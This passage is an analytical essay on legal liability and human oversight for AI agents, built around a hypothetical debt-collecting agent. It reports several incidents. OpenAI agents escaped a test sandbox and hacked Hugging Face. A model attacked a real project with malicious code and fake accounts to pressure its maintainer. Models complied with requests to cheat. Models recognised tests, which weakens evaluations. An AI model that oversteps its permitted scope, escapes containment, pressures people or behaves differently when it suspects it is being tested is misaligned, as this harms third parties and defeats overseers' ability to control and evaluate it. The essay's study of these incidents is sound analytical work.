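The negotiation experiment is more relevant, because it suggests that a false threat is a foreseeable result of telling an agent to collect money. But an ordinary negligence claim requires foreseeability, so the debtor can use this evidence to support one without asking a court to find that the agent intended anything.

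### Where the proposals disagree about Mara

Like Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay would allow courts to ascribe intentions to AI systems and would make humans pay, though they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of people who deny that AI systems can have intentions. The main difference is that Ayres and Balkin would use a general presumption, while Gervais and Nay would look at how the particular system behaves. The table shows what each approach seems to imply.

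| Situation | Ordinary negligence | Ayres and Balkin | Gervais and Nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara tests the agent carefully, but it sends a threat | Not liable | Liable if we compare the agent with an employee, otherwise not | Probably liable, because she delegated the task |
| Mara knows of the 2% risk and reads nothing | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The debtor's claim requires an intention to frighten him | The claim fails | The court may presume the intention | The court may find the intention if enough factors support it |
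| A simple program picks at random from 49 polite letters and one threat | Liable if she was careless | Liable if she was careless | Liable if she was careless, but the program has too little autonomy to count as acting intentionally |

The random program has the same 2% chance of sending a threat as the agent, yet Gervais and Nay's factors could make Mara worse off for using the agent. They could defend this on the grounds that an agent can find harmful methods nobody listed, whereas Mara can read all 50 of the program's letters in advance. That is a good reason to expect different precautions, but it does not explain why the debtor's compensation should depend on which system wrote the letter.

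The case of the careful Mara matters most because it shows who pays when nobody was at fault. Suppose the chance of a threat is 0.01%, so that reading every letter would cost more than it saved. One debtor in 10,000 still becomes ill. Under ordinary negligence law, he bears the whole $500 loss. If Mara is liable without fault, she pays an average of five cents per letter and can insure against more threats than expected. Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance or pooled compensation funds for such harms.

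This seems a good reason to make principals liable without fault when an agent does work that an employee would otherwise have done. Mara benefits from all 10,000 letters and can spread the cost over them, while the debtor did not choose the risk. Employers already pay for their employees' wrongs even when the employers are not at fault, and compensation is not a punishment, so it does not seem unfair to make Mara pay when she did nothing wrong.

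### Whether a defendant can blame a rare draw

California's rule is more limited. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" the plaintiff alleges. Because the section covers users, it would apply to Mara as well as to the developer.

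Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The airline's real policy required him to apply before flying. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

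*Moffatt* is a final decision, but it comes from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case does not show that a company is liable even if it takes such care.

The bill's author calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in a press release from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. But the bill may have changed few results, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Its main effect is probably to stop the defence from developing.

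Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier version of the bill because they feared it would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows all three, and plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. A defendant can therefore make some versions of the argument that the harmful output was a rare draw, but not others.

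| What Mara might say | Can she argue this? | Would it help her? |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent decided to threaten you, and I had nothing to do with it" | No | |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would threaten anyone" | Yes | Not if she knew of the 2% risk, but perhaps if she had tested it carefully |
| "The tests I should have done would probably not have revealed this" | Yes | Yes, unless she should also have read the letters |
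| "The developer should have prevented threats" | Yes | It might reduce her share of the damages |

The California Legislature did not define "autonomously", so the boundary is not completely clear. If Mara says "the model happened to pick an unlikely word", a court could treat this as blaming the AI or as evidence about foreseeability. A sensible test would be whether she could make the same argument about a machine with no autonomy. The owner of a factory machine that fails once in a million uses can say the failure was too rare to foresee. Mara should be able to say the same of her agent if the figures support her, but neither of them can blame the machine instead.

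California's rule is therefore compatible with ordinary negligence. It does not include Ayres and Balkin's rule about replacing humans, and Mara could still avoid paying if she was careful.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to a much larger case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident itself, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI said its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability.

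On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims that the company's practices are a public nuisance (in law, a harm to the community at large) and that it misled the public about safety. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI pay civil penalties and give up profits.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and also that the models "do not behave predictably". These claims are consistent, because OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents might attack somebody even if it could not have predicted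 which company they would attack, or when.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other labs did have the same problem, that might suggest OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it would also make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

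The court has not yet decided whether Bonta's allegations are true. If OpenAI argued that its agents acted on their own, Bonta might cite section 1714.46 in response. But that section applies to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the people of California, not Hugging Face. The court would have to decide whether a danger to the public counts as harm to the plaintiff.

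Some of the allegations are better evidence of foreseeability than others. California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if this is a small fraction of its tests, that is no excuse if OpenAI expected to run enough tests for some to go wrong. It matters more when the incidents happened and when OpenAI learned of them, because incidents it discovered only after July cannot show that it should have foreseen the attack. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. If he can prove this, it would be much stronger evidence.

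## What the accounts imply for oversight of AI agents

A court decides whether the principal took enough care only after a harm, but the people who design and set up an agent can decide beforehand how much the principal will know, control and ask for. The accounts lead to different recommendations for these decisions because they differ on what connects a principal to an outcome.

| Account | What a designer should do | In Mara's case |
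|---|---|---|
| Luck rules out intention | Let the principal see the result before it takes effect | She reads and approves each letter |
| Principals intend the range of outcomes they set up | Make bad outcomes rarer | A filter, or fewer tools for the agent |
| An unplanned route breaks the link | Have the principal say which means are acceptable | "Never mention criminal charges" |
| Principals answer without being at fault | Give a named person the job of guarding against harm | Her name and number on every letter |
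| Guilt depends on purpose or knowledge | Record what the principal asked for and was told | A log of instructions, tests and complaints |

### Approving an action

Starting a run does not settle the wording of the letter. Once Mara reads and approves a letter, she intends to send that letter, as in SELECTING.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo actions where possible, and limits that the principal can adjust. Prompts matter most for actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a letter. To avoid long delays, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the pending action. While one letter awaits Mara's approval, the agent can check which other invoices are overdue.

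Approval makes an action intentional only under the description that the principal saw. If Mara clicks yes on the prompt "Send reminder to J. Smith?", she intends to send a reminder, not a threat, even if the letter contains one. The prompt should therefore show the full letter and perhaps highlight any mention of courts or the police.

A badly designed prompt can also be unfair to the principal. If Mara has to approve 300 letters in ten minutes, it will look from the log as if she chose every word, although she had only two seconds for each letter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent.

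### Changing the odds and the plan

A lower temperature or a filter makes a threat less likely. This affects whether Mara is reckless or careless, but not what she intends.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can reduce the risk more than changing its temperature. If the agent can only fill in names and amounts on a letter that Mara wrote, it has almost no way to threaten anyone. But it also can't answer a debtor's question or offer to accept instalments, so she loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

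An explicit limit on means can change both the odds that an agent will use the forbidden means and the user's plan. The instruction "Never mention criminal charges" should make threats rarer, and any threat would then clearly depart from what Mara asked for. But if she adds the instruction only to protect herself, knowing that the agent will ignore it, her plan stays the same.

### Vague goals and cheating

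A designer can also influence what principals ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. In each of ten rounds, participants saw the result of a die roll in private, reported a number, and earned that many US cents, so they could earn more by lying.

In Study 1, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three interfaces to tell a machine how to report them. In Study 2, which had 801 participants, people with access to a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were very similar to those in Study 1.

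| Who reported, and how | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine, by rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, by examples | Chose one of three sets of examples to train it | About 50% |
| A machine, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

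Köbis and colleagues think that people prefer not to see themselves as dishonest, and that a dial lets them get false reports without spelling out a lie. This explains why the dial led to more cheating than the rules did, but not why people who wrote rules cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves, a difference the researchers had not expected.

An AI agent that collects debts might have a similar dial, running from "stay friendly" to "maximise payments". If people use it as they used the dial in the experiment, many principals who would never write a threat will choose a setting that makes threats likely. The designer would then have made threats more common and made it harder to tell which principals wanted them.

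Written instructions had a much weaker effect. The 390 people in Study 3 wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with the rules. The study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, so the vagueness of the dial probably matters more than whether the agent is a machine.

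Another 975 people acted as agents, and many refused to cheat when told to, even though they earned more by complying. By contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then added warnings, either to the model's standing instructions or to the end of the principal's message. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls in the principal's message. This supports telling an agent exactly what it must not do, instead of reminding it to be fair. All four models are now out of date, so current agents may respond differently.

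### Records of what the principal knew and wanted

HOPING, ACCEPTING and UNAWARE can all produce the same letter, so people need other evidence to tell them apart. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that to support a judgement about liability, records must show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened.

If Mara's log shows that she opened a complaint about a threat on Monday and restarted the agent unchanged on Tuesday, she was in ACCEPTING by then. The log should record that she opened the complaint, because an unread message does not show what she knew. Wishes are harder to record. A log might show that she rejected an agent that never makes threats, but it will not show that she hopes for a threat if she tells nobody.

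A principal who fears being sued may prefer to keep no records. Designers should therefore turn logging on by default and record any attempt to turn it off, because deliberately avoiding the truth is itself evidence against the principal.

### An agenda set in advance

Mara can't read every letter without giving up most of what she gains from the agent. Baum and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She could check weekly totals instead, but these would be too coarse to reveal some problems. Suppose the agent declines meetings whenever her diary is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice. Over a week, the agent undermines her commitment to supervising them.

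Their solution is to move part of the oversight to before the agent acts. The principal writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- Purposes: what the agent should achieve, and what takes priority. Mara wants to be paid but also wants to keep her customers.
- Authorisation boundaries: what the agent may do. It may offer instalments, but it may not make threats.
- Considerations: values that apply when no rule settles the matter. A debtor in serious difficulty deserves patience.
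- Escalation triggers: when the agent must hand a decision back. Mara wants to deal with any debtor who disputes the debt.

Because of the triggers, an agenda adds to approval and monitoring but does not replace them. An agenda also needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it, including training, limits built into its decision-making, and outside controls such as a monitor that can stop the agent.

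The principal then repeatedly specifies what they want, runs the agent and inspects what it did. Suppose Mara writes her agenda, lets the agent send 100 letters, and finds that it is curt with loyal customers who are a few days late. She realises that she cares about treating these customers more warmly, which she had never thought to say, and adds this to the agenda. For this process to work, she must be able to express the agenda as reasons and not just a list of rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda, and change the agenda without waiting for someone to retrain the model.

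### Tracking and tracing

The agenda is meant to give the principal "meaningful human control", an idea that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that they were extending John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of the control that moral responsibility requires. There are two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would act differently if those reasons were different.
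- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

A system can track some reasons but not others. A self-driving car, for example, may brake and change lanes perfectly but fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way to make agents track such longer-term reasons.

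They also adopt Herman Veluwenkamp's view that the system should track reasons that really count for or against an action, not whatever motivates its principal. Suppose that in HOPING the agent inferred Mara's wish from her old emails and made false threats to debtors to satisfy it. The agent would be following her motives, but she would not have meaningful control of it, because as a creditor she has good reason not to make false threats.

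Sampling makes tracking a matter of degree. If Mara bans threats and the share of letters containing them falls from 2% to 0.1%, the agent is clearly responding to her reasons, but one letter in a thousand still goes against them. Baum and colleagues don't set a failure rate above which an agent stops tracking its agenda, which makes it harder to decide who must answer for a harm.

### Who answers when oversight fails

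Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of case.

| Case | An example from Mara | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | She inspected letters regularly, and the agent made a kind of threat that nobody had foreseen | Mara, without blame |
| The principal was careless in writing, inspecting or revising | She never looked at a single letter | Mara, who may also deserve blame |
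| The technology failed to carry out a reasonable agenda | The agent ignored her clear ban on threats | The provider |
| Several agents or principals were involved | Her agent negotiated with the debtor's agent | They leave this open |

The first and third cases can overlap, and then Mara and the provider would each be fully answerable. But it is hard to tell when a technical failure has occurred. An agent that breaks a clear ban in one run out of 10,000 may be as reliable as anyone could make it, but if it breaks the ban in one run out of 20, the provider has sold Mara an agent that does not follow instructions. The debtor's letter looks the same either way, so somebody has to estimate how often the agent breaks the ban.

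### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda does not remove moral luck. They say that the principal's luck then depends on whether her agenda happens to cover the situations that arise, rather than on how the agent happens to behave. In their view, this luck affects what answer she can give, but she must give one either way.

This works for gaps in the agenda but doesn't account for the random draw. Suppose Mara and Lena write identical agendas banning threats, and each agent breaks the ban on average once in 1,000 runs. Mara's agent may send a threat on a day when Lena's does not, even though neither agenda has a gap.

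Another objection is that agendas and inspection records create an illusion of control. A firm could fill in the documents to satisfy a regulator without changing what its agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework cannot prevent this, but they argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, because a genuine agenda contains reasons and a genuine inspection involves looking for patterns across many actions. The principal also remains answerable for what the agent does, even when the paperwork is good.

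The tracking condition suggests a more direct check. An inspector could run the agent in a simulation with and without the ban on threats in Mara's agenda. If threats are equally common in both cases, the ban is not controlling whether the agent makes them.

Baum and colleagues think the evidence suggests that current agents do not meet the framework's technical requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, people should delay using them until it is possible. Firms are unlikely to delay voluntarily, so whether they do depends largely on what the law requires.

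### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda is compatible with these requirements. Mara can compare records with her agenda to help her monitor the agent, and she can interrupt it using outside controls.

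Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. It is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as a "substantial modification" of the system, which would give the user a provider's duties.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Annex III covers uses such as hiring and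 credit scoring, so an agent that only chases a small firm's invoices probably falls outside it.

The same regulation deals directly with unintended outputs. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers users only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images, and the regulation's introduction says that it does not cover accidental generation. The ban covers providers, even if they never intended the images, when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Whether it covers a provider therefore depends partly on the system's outcome distribution, but the introduction gives no figure for how often an outcome must recur to be reproducible.

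### What clean runs can rule out

Repeated runs can help to show whether a harm was a fluke, but even if none of them produces a harm, the true rate may not be zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

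p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have revealed at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Harms this still allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Mara's 100 clean trial letters therefore could not rule out a 2% rate of threats, and she would have needed about 150 to do so. Similarly, 1,000 clean runs should not reassure a company that sends a million letters a year, because it could still send 3,000 threats a year.

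The calculation also assumes the test runs resemble real use. Suppose the agent makes threats only after a debtor insults it. If Mara repeats the task 1,000 times with polite debtors, she will see no threats and may wrongly conclude the original threat was a fluke. She should also restart the agent from just after the insult and see what it does.

### Replaying the July incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge. In the worst run, the model attacked a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

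Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Under those conditions, the model exceeded its permitted scope too often for this to be chance, but we can't infer from this figure how readily it would repeat the worst attack.

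In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code. They gave it a summary of its earlier work and simulated everything that happened next, so that nobody was at risk. They also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every replay they observed, so from that point on the attack was close to being its normal behaviour.

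When the summary also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The explicit limit on means made a large difference but was not enough by itself. With only 25 replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A ban might also work better in the principal's own instructions than in a summary.

When asked separately, the model often said that the attack would harm a real person, but then continued it when the task resumed. So principals cannot rely on asking an agent how it would behave. The reasons the model gave were also unreliable. For example, it inferred from a project file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that bad reasoning of this kind can mislead a monitor that reads it. An escalation trigger should therefore not depend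 entirely on the agent's own judgement. A filter that holds back any letter containing "criminal" would work regardless of why Mara's agent used the word.

The researchers also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for not doing so |
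|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. If a model held back mainly because it could not open an email account, it might attack once someone gave it an account. A principal who reads a clean test report should therefore ask what stopped the agent. All these tests concerned cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would threaten debtors.

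### Tests that a model can recognise

Clean runs are also weaker evidence if the model realises it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of the simulated scenarios. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether these models are safer or just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra, however, stated in 89% of scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real.

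Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 clean runs, only about 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also said that the real person it attacked was simulated.

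Mara can avoid much of the problem by testing the agent on real work. If she reads its first 1,000 letters to real debtors before they go out, the agent has no artificial scenario to recognise, and she can stop any threat before it reaches a debtor. If she finds no threats, the 0.3% bound applies to the letters she actually sends, at least until the provider changes the model. She could then read only a sample, plus any letter the filter holds back.
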